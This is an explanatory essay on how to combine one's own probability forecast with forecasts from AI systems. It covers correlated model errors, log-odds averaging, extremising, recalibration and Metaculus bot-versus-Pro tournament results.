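One recent experiment with language models seems to contradict the puzzle. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted weights for 15 models on 160 resolved questions, then tested them on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The plain average scored 0.313 and the fitted weights scored 0.241. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative. The largest weights, positive or negative, tended to go to the models with the most independent errors, and a model's weight was almost unrelated to its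 accuracy.

However, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The models had no search tools, and their plain average was no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Douven also found a formula that used only two of the models and scored 0.243, almost as good as the fitted weights. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a forecast between 27% and 73%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. A plain average of competent forecasters would leave much less room for improvement.

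### One source, a few or all of them

If you consult several AIs, you also have to decide how many to include. In their 2014 work on "select crowds", the psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed ranking forecasters by recent accuracy and averaging the forecasts of the best few, perhaps five. Picking only the top forecaster relies heavily on a ranking that may be mostly luck, while averaging everybody includes people who know very little. A small group protects you against both problems, and a rough ranking is enough to choose it.

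Metaculus's tournaments are a good test because the site ranks the bots on one set of questions and compares them with its Pro forecasters on another. It takes each team's median forecast and calculates a head-to-head score, a per-question comparison that is positive if the bots did better and negative if the humans did. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four did best, but the differences among those team sizes were well within the noise. Scores got worse beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around fifty bots.

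The pattern was the same in the summer. Wilson reports that the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Teams of thirty or more also did worse than the top ten. These results favour a team of the best bots over both the single best bot and the full field, although the advantage over the single best bot is less certain.

Selecting the best human forecasters on the same site has worked less well. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, compared small teams of top forecasters with everyone else who had answered the question. Teams of five never beat the others on average. Teams of ten to twenty sometimes did, and teams of twenty or more reliably did, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters.

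The two results are compatible, because the benefit of averaging depends on which forecasters are in the pool. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact identity for plain averages to explain why some models are worth adding. The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the average. If you forecast 30%, the AI forecasts 60% and the event happens, your squared errors are 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.325. Both forecasts are 15 percentage points from their average of 45%, so subtracting 0.0225 gives 0.3025, the squared error of a 45% forecast.

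Adding a forecaster to a group improves the group's average forecast only if the forecaster adds more disagreement than error. A crowd of Metaculus enthusiasts can include many mediocre forecasters who are wrong in different ways. Weak bots may add a lot of error and little disagreement, since many of them use the same few language models.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at Mantic, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They tried all 101 ways to draw five forecasts per question from five models, with no more than three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but replacing it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini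 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could substitute for the other.

The team used the same 113 questions to choose the best combination and to score it, so its advantage is probably exaggerated. The ranking of the models is more believable than the exact figures, as Aitchison and colleagues themselves say. The builder of the highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament reached the same conclusion about Grok, and included it because its forecasts correlate weakly with those of the other models.

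Combining even a large group of forecasts improves accuracy less when their errors are similar. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines 28 models that contributed to a US collection of COVID-19 forecasts. If their errors had been independent and unbiased, combining them should have improved accuracy by 97%, but the actual improvement was 34%. Many of the models belonged to a few families whose members made nearly identical errors, often with correlations above 0.95, so the group provided far fewer than 28 independent forecasts.

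### Whether a weaker source can still help

In your example, you are the weaker forecaster and want to know whether your 30% is still useful. Alur and colleagues tested a similar case in which the AI was the weaker one. They asked their system about 322 prediction markets on five different dates each, for a total of 1,610 questions, and compared its forecasts with the market prices, which it could not see. The system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better), so anyone choosing only one source should have chosen the market.

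The best mixture gave a third of the weight to the AI and two-thirds to the market. It scored 0.106, better than either alone. Each question's score used weights fitted on the other questions, so the comparison with the market is fair. By the Bates–Granger formula, these figures imply an error correlation of about 0.8. The correlation would have had to reach about 0.94 for the AI to add nothing.

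Even with 1,610 questions, the weights were uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47% for the AI's share. This uncertainty matters less because an equal split would have scored about 0.107 by the same formula, nearly as good as the fitted weights.

On an easier set of 76 market questions, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 (lower is better). A fitted mixture of the two gave the AI 87% of the weight, with an interval from 42% to 100%, and scored 0.079, worse than the AI alone. Including the weaker market forecast may have helped in principle, but 76 questions were too few to estimate how much weight it should get.

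The larger test is encouraging for you, with two reservations. First, it was a backtest, so a search result could have revealed an outcome and made the AI's forecast seem to add information that the market price lacked. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and removing the suspicious ones barely changed the scores on another set of questions. Second, the AI researched each question without seeing the market price, but you may have based your 30% on the same articles the AI read. If so, your errors would be more like the AI's than the market's were, and your forecast should get less weight.

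At the other extreme, an AI can agree so closely with a source you already have that it is useless to you. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes GPT-4.5's forecasts because they had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices in an earlier analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Judgment has an interest in this criticism because it sells human forecasts, but the point is sound. A forecast that nearly copies the market price gives you no reason to change your own if you already know the price, though it could be very valuable if you don't.

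### When two AIs agree

Suppose you ask a second AI, built by another company, and it also says 60%. Its agreement may be weak confirmation if the two AIs tend to make the same errors. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this risk with medical tests. One person in a thousand has a disease, and a positive test is ten times as likely in someone who has it, so a positive result raises your chance of having it to about 1%. A second positive result from an independent, equally accurate test would raise it to about 9%. But if the second test tends to give a false positive whenever the first one does, treating the two as independent would make you far too worried.

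Running the same AI again is the clearest case of a redundant test. Averaging ten runs of the system built by Alur and colleagues improved its score on ForecastBench questions only from 0.1182 to 0.1140. If the runs are equally accurate, these scores imply a correlation of about 0.96 between their errors. On the market questions, most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

Models from different companies are less alike, but their errors are still highly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The error correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. These figures barely changed when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle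 with noise".

Some of that correlation comes from luck that would affect any forecaster. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions, so luck can't explain much more than 0.084 of the models' scores, which were between 0.16 and 0.18. If the rest of their errors had been unrelated, the correlations would have been around 0.5, so the models must have made many of the same avoidable mistakes. All three overestimated how often events happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may come from missing the same later news, since the prompt contained only the question and some background. Models that can search might share fewer errors, or they might all find the same articles.

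Spiro contrasts the average of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds. That comparison is doubtful, because people answering these yes-or-no questions would be subject to the same luck as the models. Still, averaging such similar models has limited benefits. The average of all three would score about 0.15, and averaging infinitely many equally similar models would only improve that to about 0.14, much worse than the human crowd.

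*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of shared luck by using benchmark questions with more than one wrong answer. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They often do, especially if they are related, but two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Pairs of accurate models also tended to agree on more of their mistakes than weaker pairs did. If this holds for forecasting, choosing the two best AIs would often mean choosing two that make the same mistakes.

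You can estimate what the second AI's agreement is worth by treating the two AIs as one source and applying the formula again. Suppose the second AI is as accurate as the first and each AI's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with yours. Before you asked the second AI, your weight was 18% and your forecast was 55%.

| Error correlation between the AIs | Your weight | Your forecast if both give 60% |
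|---|---|---|
| 1 (a copy) | 18% | 55% |
| 0.96 (another run of the same system) | 14% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 57% |
| 0.8 | −4% | 61% |

Another run of the same system moves you by about one point, and a fairly similar system moves you by two or three. In the bottom row, the AIs are as different from each other as each is from you, and together they are accurate enough that you should just adopt their number. (Whether several forecasters who agree on 60% should sometimes take you well beyond it is the question of extremising.)

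Knowing what each AI had read would help you judge how much their agreement should count. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) considers a simplified model in which every document introduces its own independent error and each AI averages over the documents it reads. If all the AIs read the same documents, their errors are identical and averaging their forecasts doesn't improve accuracy. If each reads the same number of documents but different ones, some of the errors cancel. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because real documents often repeat each other and two AIs can misread different documents in the same way. If both AIs cite the same three news stories about OpenAI's plans, their agreement should count about as much as agreement between two runs of the same AI.

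Your forecast would change more if the two AIs disagreed. If the second AI forecast 40%, the two would average 50%, and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, your forecast would fall from 55% to 48%. That is a little more than twice the change you would make if the second AI agreed with the first.

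## Combining the forecasts and deciding whether to extremise

A weighted average of your 30% and the AI's 60% lies between the two, unless one of the weights is negative. But if each of you has evidence that the other lacks, the best combined forecast can be well above 60% or even below 30%, although both of you are calibrated and neither has made a mistake. The usual correction is to extremise, which means averaging the forecasts and then moving the result further from the base rate.

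### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The plain average of your 30% and the AI's 60% is 45%. Averaging the log odds instead (−0.85 for you and +0.41 for the AI) gives −0.22, or 44.5%. If you give the AI 80% of the weight, both methods give 54%. For forecasts between about 10% and 90%, the two methods seldom differ by more than three points.

The two methods part when one of the forecasts is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose you stay at 30% and split the weight equally:

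| The AI's forecast | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 44.5% |
| 99% | 64.5% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 65% | 95% |

When the AI's forecast rises from 99% to 99.9%, its odds increase about tenfold, but the plain average of the forecasts barely changes. Neyman illustrates what plain averaging can miss with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and splits almost all her probability between the other two. A second expert does the same after looking under the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the plain average gives that bed only 50%, while averaging log odds gives it 95%.

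However, a log-odds average is more sensitive to blunders. If the AI gave 99.9% because it mistook a rumour for a filing, and the event didn't happen, your Brier score would be 0.91 with the log-odds average and 0.42 with the plain average. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% would override yours completely. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging the crowd's log odds scored 0.116, while averaging its probabilities scored 0.122. Log odds are therefore a reasonable default if you check near-certain forecasts first.

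### Two forecasts of 2/3

A basket holds an ordinary coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters have to say how likely it is to be the two-headed one. Each of them sees a flip that comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so the odds go from even to 2 to 1, and both forecasters give 2/3.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses this example to show that the forecasts alone don't tell you how to combine them. If both forecasters saw the same flip, there is only one piece of evidence, and the combined forecast should be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the combined forecast should be 4/5.

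Averaging gives 2/3 in both cases, whichever scale you use. With two different flips, the log-odds average is too low because, as Neyman explains, it treats the forecasters' combined evidence as only as strong as one typical forecaster's. When the evidence is independent, you should add it instead of averaging it. The two flips are therefore a counterexample to a view Douven mentions, that averaging log odds is the right method when forecasters are calibrated and their judgments are independent given the outcome.

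If you initially thought the two forecasters were equally likely to have seen the same flip or different flips, and both then say 2/3, your forecast should be 73%. That is slightly closer to 2/3 than to 4/5 because they are more likely to agree if they saw the same flip.

In another of Neyman's examples, forecasters predict whether a coin will land heads tomorrow, when its chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who has seen it land heads once should say 2/3, as before. If two forecasters have seen different flips, both heads, the right combined forecast is 3/4 instead of 4/5. The flips are evidence about the coin, and even someone who knew the coin perfectly would be unsure about tomorrow. Similarly, two polls of different voters are both evidence about today's opinion, but not about what might change before the election. You can add the full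 weight of two pieces of evidence only if they would be unrelated once you knew the outcome.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

The two-headed coin also shows what goes wrong when you average over many questions. A forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is the ordinary one, and gives 0%. If the forecasters always see different flips, there are three possible results:

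| Flips | How often | Average forecast | Chance the coin is two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 5 in 8 | 67% | 80% |
| One of each | 2 in 8 | 33% | 0% |
| Both tails | 1 in 8 | 0% | 0% |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their average is too close to the base rate of 50% whenever either of them sees heads. One forecaster alone has an expected Brier score of 0.167, the average has 0.139, and someone who combined the evidence correctly would have 0.100. Averaging therefore achieves less than half of the possible improvement over a single forecaster.

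Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average that gives some weight to two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too cautious.

An equal mixture of two calibrated forecasters is not calibrated if their forecasts sometimes differ. Suppose you multiply each of a forecaster's probabilities by the outcome, 1 or 0, and average the results. If she is calibrated, this equals the average square of her probabilities, because the outcome averages x on the occasions when she says x. For the mixture, the same calculation gives the number halfway between the two forecasters' average squares. A calibrated mixture would need that number to equal its own average square, but squaring a mixture gives less than mixing the squares whenever the forecasts differ. For example, 0.45² is 0.2025, while 0.3² and 0.6² average 0.225. Because of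 this shortfall, when the mixture moves one point away from the base rate, the frequency of the event moves, on average, by more than a point.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the result to forecasts of any quantity, such as economic growth, and explained it by how much forecasts vary. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing always gives the base rate, and one who knows everything gives only 0% or 100%, so forecasts vary more as information grows. A combined forecast that used everyone's information would vary at least as much as the best-informed person's. An average never varies more than the most variable forecast in it, so its spread resembles that of a less informed forecaster.

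Satopää and Ungar found one exception, in which all the weight goes to a forecaster who already knows everything the others know. If the AI is that forecaster, you should copy its forecast. They thought this case extremely unlikely in practice, but they were thinking of groups of experts. It is much more likely when you have read a dozen articles and the AI has searched through hundreds.

### Why forecasters disagree

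Averaging makes sense if every forecaster is trying to measure the same thing and making small random errors, which Satopää and colleagues call the measurement error framework. Ten people who estimate the length of a table will get closer to the truth by averaging, and nobody would extremise the result. Satopää and colleagues think this framework describes forecasting poorly, because it implies that everyone applies the same procedure to the same data.

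Their alternative, the partial information framework, assumes that each forecaster is calibrated and that forecasts differ only because people have different information or use different parts of it. In one version of the model, there is a large pool of tiny pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. If two forecasters see the same pieces, their forecasts are the same and the average needs no extremising. The less their pieces overlap, the further the average should move from the base rate.

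Two people can read the same article and still have different information in this sense. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks only the economy decides elections and ignores everything else in the news. An AI may have found every article you found but used them differently.

Knowing the amount of overlap may still not be enough to combine the forecasts well. The following example adapts an abstract one from Satopää and colleagues. Suppose half of a hospital's patients take one drug and, independently, half take another. You know only that a patient took the first drug, and the AI knows only that he took the second. In both versions below, the base rate of recovery is 50%, and each of you should give him a 60% chance of recovering.

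| Chance of recovery | Both drugs | One drug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs interact badly | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| The drugs work best together | 100% | 20% | 60% |

In both hospitals, your evidence is completely separate from the AI's and you both forecast 60%, but the right combined forecast is 40% in one and 100% in the other. Extremising rules assume that if two pieces of evidence each raise the probability on their own, they also raise it together. This assumption is usually reasonable, but you can't check it from the forecasts.

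### Starting from the base rate

Now suppose that your evidence about OpenAI's filing is independent of the AI's, and that about 20% of companies in its position file in time. The base odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Your 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43, so your evidence multiplied the base odds by 1.71. The AI's 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, so its evidence multiplied them by 6. Using both gives

0.25 × 1.71 × 6 = 2.57

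which is a probability of 72%. In log odds the same sum is −1.39 + 0.54 + 1.79 = 0.94.

If the base rate is 50%, the base odds are 1. Your evidence now multiplies them by 0.43 and the AI's by 1.5, so the combined odds are 0.64, or 39%.

| Base rate | Your evidence multiplies the odds by | The AI's multiplies them by | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.86 | 13.5 | 85% |
| 20% | 1.71 | 6 | 72% |
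| 30% | 1 | 3.5 | 60% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 1.5 | 39% |

If the base rate is below 30%, you and the AI have both found evidence for the event, so the combined forecast goes above 60%. If the base rate is exactly 30%, you have found no evidence either way, so the combined forecast should match the AI's.

With a base rate of 20%, your forecast of 30% is a reason to think the event more likely than the AI does. A weighted average instead pulls the AI's higher forecast down towards yours. Averaging can still be right if you think the AI has overreacted to something, since a lower forecast from a careful person is some evidence of that. It makes no sense if you trust the AI's forecast and merely have extra information that favours the event.

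Many people extremise by moving an average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, which assumes a base rate of 50%. Satopää and Ungar warn against this with the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, this rule would lower it, but it should go up, because the forecasters have evidence of rain. You could easily make the same mistake with your 45%. Multiplying its log odds by 2.5, a factor that has worked well in tournaments, would lower it to 38%. If the base rate is 20% and the evidence is independent, your forecast should be 72%.

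You also need to know whether the AI started from the same base rate as you. Suppose you started from 20% but the AI chose a different set of comparable companies and started from 40%. Its evidence then multiplied the odds by only 2.25, and if you keep your own base rate, the combined forecast is 49%. An AI's forecast is much easier to combine with your own if the AI also publishes its base rate.

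### A rule for unknown overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked how well you can do if you have no idea how the experts' information fits together. They measure a rule by how much it improves on the base rate, as a share of the improvement available to someone who knew everything the experts knew. Then they look for the arrangement of information that makes the rule do worst. With two experts, the guarantees are:

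| Rule | Guaranteed share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Pick one expert at random | 0.500 |
| Average the two | 0.706 |
| Average, then move away from a known base rate | 0.760 |

No rule can guarantee more than 0.706 if you see only the two forecasts, or more than 0.760 if you also know the base rate. In the worst case, knowing the base rate therefore helps about a quarter as much as consulting both experts instead of one at random.

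These guarantees require a condition called informational substitutes, which roughly means that each new piece of information is worth less the more you already know. For an example where it fails, suppose two experts each see a different fair coin, and the event happens if the coins land differently. Each expert says 50%, whatever she sees. Together they know the answer, but their forecasts are always the same, so no rule for combining them can improve on the base rate.

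A weak version of the condition guarantees the 0.500 but nothing better. Suppose that half the time each expert knows the answer, and the other half they are in the two-coin situation. On average, the second expert's information is worth exactly as much as the first's, so the weak condition holds. But half the time you hear only two forecasts of 50%, and no way of combining them will help. Neyman and Roughgarden get the higher guarantees from a stricter version, which requires that announcing one expert's information to everybody always makes it easier for any group of experts to predict another group's opinion.

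For two experts, the best extremising under their approach multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by about 1.29. If the base rate is 20%, your plain average of 45% is 25 points above it, so you would move to 52%. That is still below the AI's 60%, because the rule treats the experts alike even though you have reason to think the AI is better. A worst-case guarantee protects you when you know nothing about the experts, but it is too cautious if you know that the AI has read most of what you have.

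### Extremising in forecasting tournaments

The best-known evidence for extremising comes from a tournament on international events that recruited about 2,000 people. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) combined the forecasts on 80 of the tournament's questions with two possible answers, and looked for the log-odds multiplier that gave the best Brier score. They did this separately for people who rated themselves as more or less expert on each question.

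| Forecasts combined | Best multiplier | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The gains are large, and the non-experts' average ended up scoring better than the experts'. The multipliers were fitted to the same questions used for scoring, which makes the results look a little better than they should, although fitting a single number to 80 questions leaves limited room for overfitting.

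Baron and colleagues give two reasons why extremising helped, one of which is random error near the ends of the probability scale. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecast can be at most ten points too high but up to ninety points too low. Suppose two people miss by the same amount in log odds but in opposite directions, one giving 97.6% and the other 66.8%. The average of their probabilities is 82%. Averaging their log odds instead gives 90%, and the median of a large group should also be about right.

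But the medians needed extremising too, and the second reason applies to them. People who know that they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50%. If different people are missing different things, the group has more information than any one member, so the median forecast is too cautious for what the group knows. On this account, the multipliers for the medians imply that experts reported about 56% of the log odds that the group's information justified, and non-experts about 43%. A forecaster who holds back like this has not made a mistake, and may be perfectly calibrated on her own.

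Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found similar results with over 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events. Their method averages the log odds and multiplies the average by a single number, and it beat several widely used alternatives. The best multipliers in their data ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9, so the evidence that extremising helps is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier.

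Results on Metaculus have been less encouraging. On the same 850 or so questions, multiplying the log odds by 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score (0.115 instead of 0.116) and worsened a score that punishes confident errors more heavily. Metaculus users can usually see the crowd's forecast before they give their own, so they share more information than people who forecast separately. Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best multiplier was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) calls this opposite correction anti-extremising.

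Multipliers from these tournaments aren't suitable for combining two forecasts. Roughly 900 people answered a typical question in the study by Baron and colleagues, and a group that size has far more scattered information than you and one AI. If two forecasters have completely independent evidence, adding it together doubles the average forecast's distance from the base rate in log odds. Any overlap calls for a smaller multiplier, so 2 is normally the maximum. Neyman reports a rule of thumb from the tournament data that gives each of m forecasters a weight of 2/m, so the weights add up to 2. Two forecasters would get a weight of 1 each, as if the AI had read nothing that you had. With a base rate of 20%, this would take you to 72%.

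### When the forecast comes from an AI

An AI's 60% may already be the result of averaging and extremising. Alur and colleagues showed that Platt scaling, which they use to correct their system's hedging, is mathematically a form of extremising. They suspect that the hedging comes from training the models on human feedback. Even when an outcome is certain, a model will often give 95% to allow for unexpected events. If the AI's 60% has already been recalibrated in this way, extremising it again by multiplying its log odds by 1.73 raises it to 67%, an increase that nothing about the event justifies.

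Recalibration can improve an AI's forecasts considerably. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.146 for single forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, 0.143 for an average of three, and 0.129 after recalibration by Platt scaling. The average gap between the model's probabilities and how often events happened fell from about 10 percentage points to 3. But for another model, recalibrated forecasts scored 0.142, barely better than the 0.143 for an average of ten runs. On Metaculus, recalibrating bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments improved their scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016.

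Only part of these gains came from making forecasts more extreme. The share of Claude's forecasts on the right side of 50% rose from 80% to 83%, and multiplying log odds can't move a forecast across 50%. Platt scaling can also add a constant to the log odds, which moves every forecast up or down, and this must have produced some of the gains. That fits Spiro's finding that language models overestimate how often events happen. If your AI has the same bias and nobody has corrected it, pushing a 60% forecast higher would make the error worse.

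Recalibration also adds no information about which events will happen. If you picked at random one event that happened and one that didn't, there was a 72% chance that Claude had given the higher probability to the one that happened, both before and after recalibration. For the human forecasts in the same comparison, the chance was 96%.

One correction may not suit every kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that an AI forecaster tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics. The developers therefore tried a version of Platt scaling with a separate adjustment for each source. You can't estimate such adjustments from a few graded forecasts. Even telling whether events an AI rates at 60% happen 60% or 67% of the time would take about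 200 resolved forecasts near that level.

The AI may also have used a number that you used. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether a company would mention a given word on its earnings call. Showing a language model the market's probability and asking it to assess that figure against the evidence improved its calibration. Mixing the resulting forecasts with the same market price improved them further. This supports averaging forecasts that share information. If your 30% and the AI's 60% both started from the same market price, you can still add what each of you learned beyond it, but you should count the price only once.

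### Whether to go past the AI's number

After recalibrating the AI's forecast, you still have to decide whether to extremise its combination with yours. Recalibration corrects the AI's own caution, but averaging two forecasts also loses evidence, which extremising recovers. Even if the AI's 60% is perfectly calibrated, its average with your 30% may still be too cautious.

Suppose the AI's number is calibrated, and call k the share of your evidence, measured in log odds, that it has not already taken into account. If your extra evidence is independent of the AI's, the combined forecast is

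final log odds = AI's log odds + k × (your log odds − base rate's log odds)

If the AI has seen all your evidence, k is 0 and you copy its forecast. If it has seen none of your evidence, k is 1 and you add all of yours to the AI's, as in the calculation that gave 72%.

| Share of your evidence that is new to the AI | Base rate 20% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| A quarter | 63% | 55% |
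| Half | 66% | 50% |
| All | 72% | 39% |

k is probably small if the AI has good search tools and newspapers cover the question. You would then stay close to 60%, moving slightly up if your own evidence puts you above the base rate and slightly down if it puts you below. A larger k needs a specific reason, such as a conversation you had or a document that isn't online. You can test for overlap by giving the AI your evidence and seeing whether its forecast changes.

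If you can't tell how much of your evidence is new, a middle figure is safer than either extreme. With a base rate of 20%, choosing 72% when the right figure is 60%, or the reverse, worsens your expected Brier score by 0.0144. Choosing 66% worsens it by 0.0036 in either case.

The formula also assumes that both forecasts are calibrated. If you know that events the AI puts at 60% in cases like this happen only half the time, you should correct its forecast to 50% before combining the two. With a base rate of 20% and independent evidence, the combined forecast is then 63% instead of 72%. Adding the evidence from both forecasts also adds their errors, so extremising is a poor choice when the AI might be overconfident, and a short record rarely rules that out.

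When you and the AI have read the same material but judge it differently, there is no separate evidence to add. Your disagreement is then closer to that of two people measuring the same table, and the better method is a weighted average, with weights that reflect your relative accuracy.

You face the same choice when several AIs agree. If the base rate is 20% and two AIs with independent evidence both give 60%, the combined odds are 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9, so your forecast should be 90%. If they have read the same articles and weighed them in the same way, it should stay at 60%. Spiro's high error correlations between models from different companies suggest that the second case is usually closer to the truth. Treating repeated runs of one AI as independent evidence is plainly wrong, since ten runs at 60% would give odds of about fifteen million to one.

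## How accurate AI forecasters have been in live tests

Every rule so far depends on how accurate the AI is compared with you. A few graded forecasts tell you little about that, so it makes sense to start from how well similar systems have done. Live tests are the most useful evidence because the AI forecasts events that haven't happened yet, so it can't have read the answers, as it could in a backtest.

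### Bots against Metaculus's Pros

Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which bots answer several hundred questions and ten Pros answer about a hundred of the same ones. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. All 297 questions resolved between January and May. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

The site picked a team of ten bots by their results on the questions that the Pros had not answered. Picking them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on the questions used to compare the team with the Pros.

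To get the head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question, take the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, divide it by the probability that the Pros gave, and multiply the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the Pros had given your 30% and the bots the AI's 60%, the bots would have scored +69 if the event happened and −56 if it didn't. These are the averages for each season, with the 95% confidence intervals that Metaculus gives for the first five:

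| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means roughly that when the Pros gave a 60% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots gave it 49%. At −1.25, the bots gave it a little over 59%.

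Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the two teams were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The interval in the last row of the table, which is derived from the p-value, is consistent with either team being about six points better than the other.

The scores are not fully comparable across seasons because the test changed. According to Metaculus, the bot "team" in late 2024 was a single bot. Every question had a yes-or-no answer until early 2025, when, according to Wilson and Bash, the site added numeric and multiple-choice questions. The bots showed no clear trend over the first four seasons, and their true level could have been about −15 throughout. They improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026 by much more than luck could explain, but there are no scores for the months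 in between, so the improvement could have been gradual or sudden.

The bots' forecasts have also moved closer to the Pros'. The confidence interval was less than half as wide in spring 2026 as in April–June 2025, with about the same number of shared questions, so the scores must have varied less from one question to the next. In spring 2026 the score on a typical question differed from the average by about 18 points, which is the difference in score between giving 60% and 50% to what happened. Your disagreement of thirty percentage points with the AI would be unusual between these two teams.

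In spring 2026, the Pros and the bots had nearly the same average score, but the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win any given question, the Pros would have won that many less than 1% of the time. The averages were close because the bots often won by larger margins when they did win.

### One bot against one Pro

You are consulting one AI rather than a team of ten, so the individual rankings are closer to your situation. On the 99 shared questions in spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth with an average of 20.5 points, which measure how much better a participant did than the others. The best Pro averaged 25.3 and the lowest 18.6. The gap was smaller in summer, when Wilson reports that Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

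Metaculus ranks by total points, which penalises skipping questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came fifteenth, but its average score of 23.2 was higher than those of six Pros. The confidence interval for that average runs from 11 to 35, so the bot may have been lucky. It may also have answered easier questions. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

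The results also varied by type of question:

| Type of question | Shared questions, spring 2026 | Bots' score, spring 2026 | Bots' score, April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −2.5 | −14.8 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −5.0 | −32.9 |
| Numeric | 21 | +3.5 | −23.2 |

The OpenAI question is yes-or-no, so −2.5 is a slightly better guide to it than the overall −1.25. But the samples are small, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the differences. The bots improved substantially on all three question types.

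Specialised systems produced the close results. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which each give one language model a news summary and a standard prompt. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not come about. In every earlier tournament, at least one of these bots reached the top ten. In spring 2026 none did, and only one, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, reached the top twenty.

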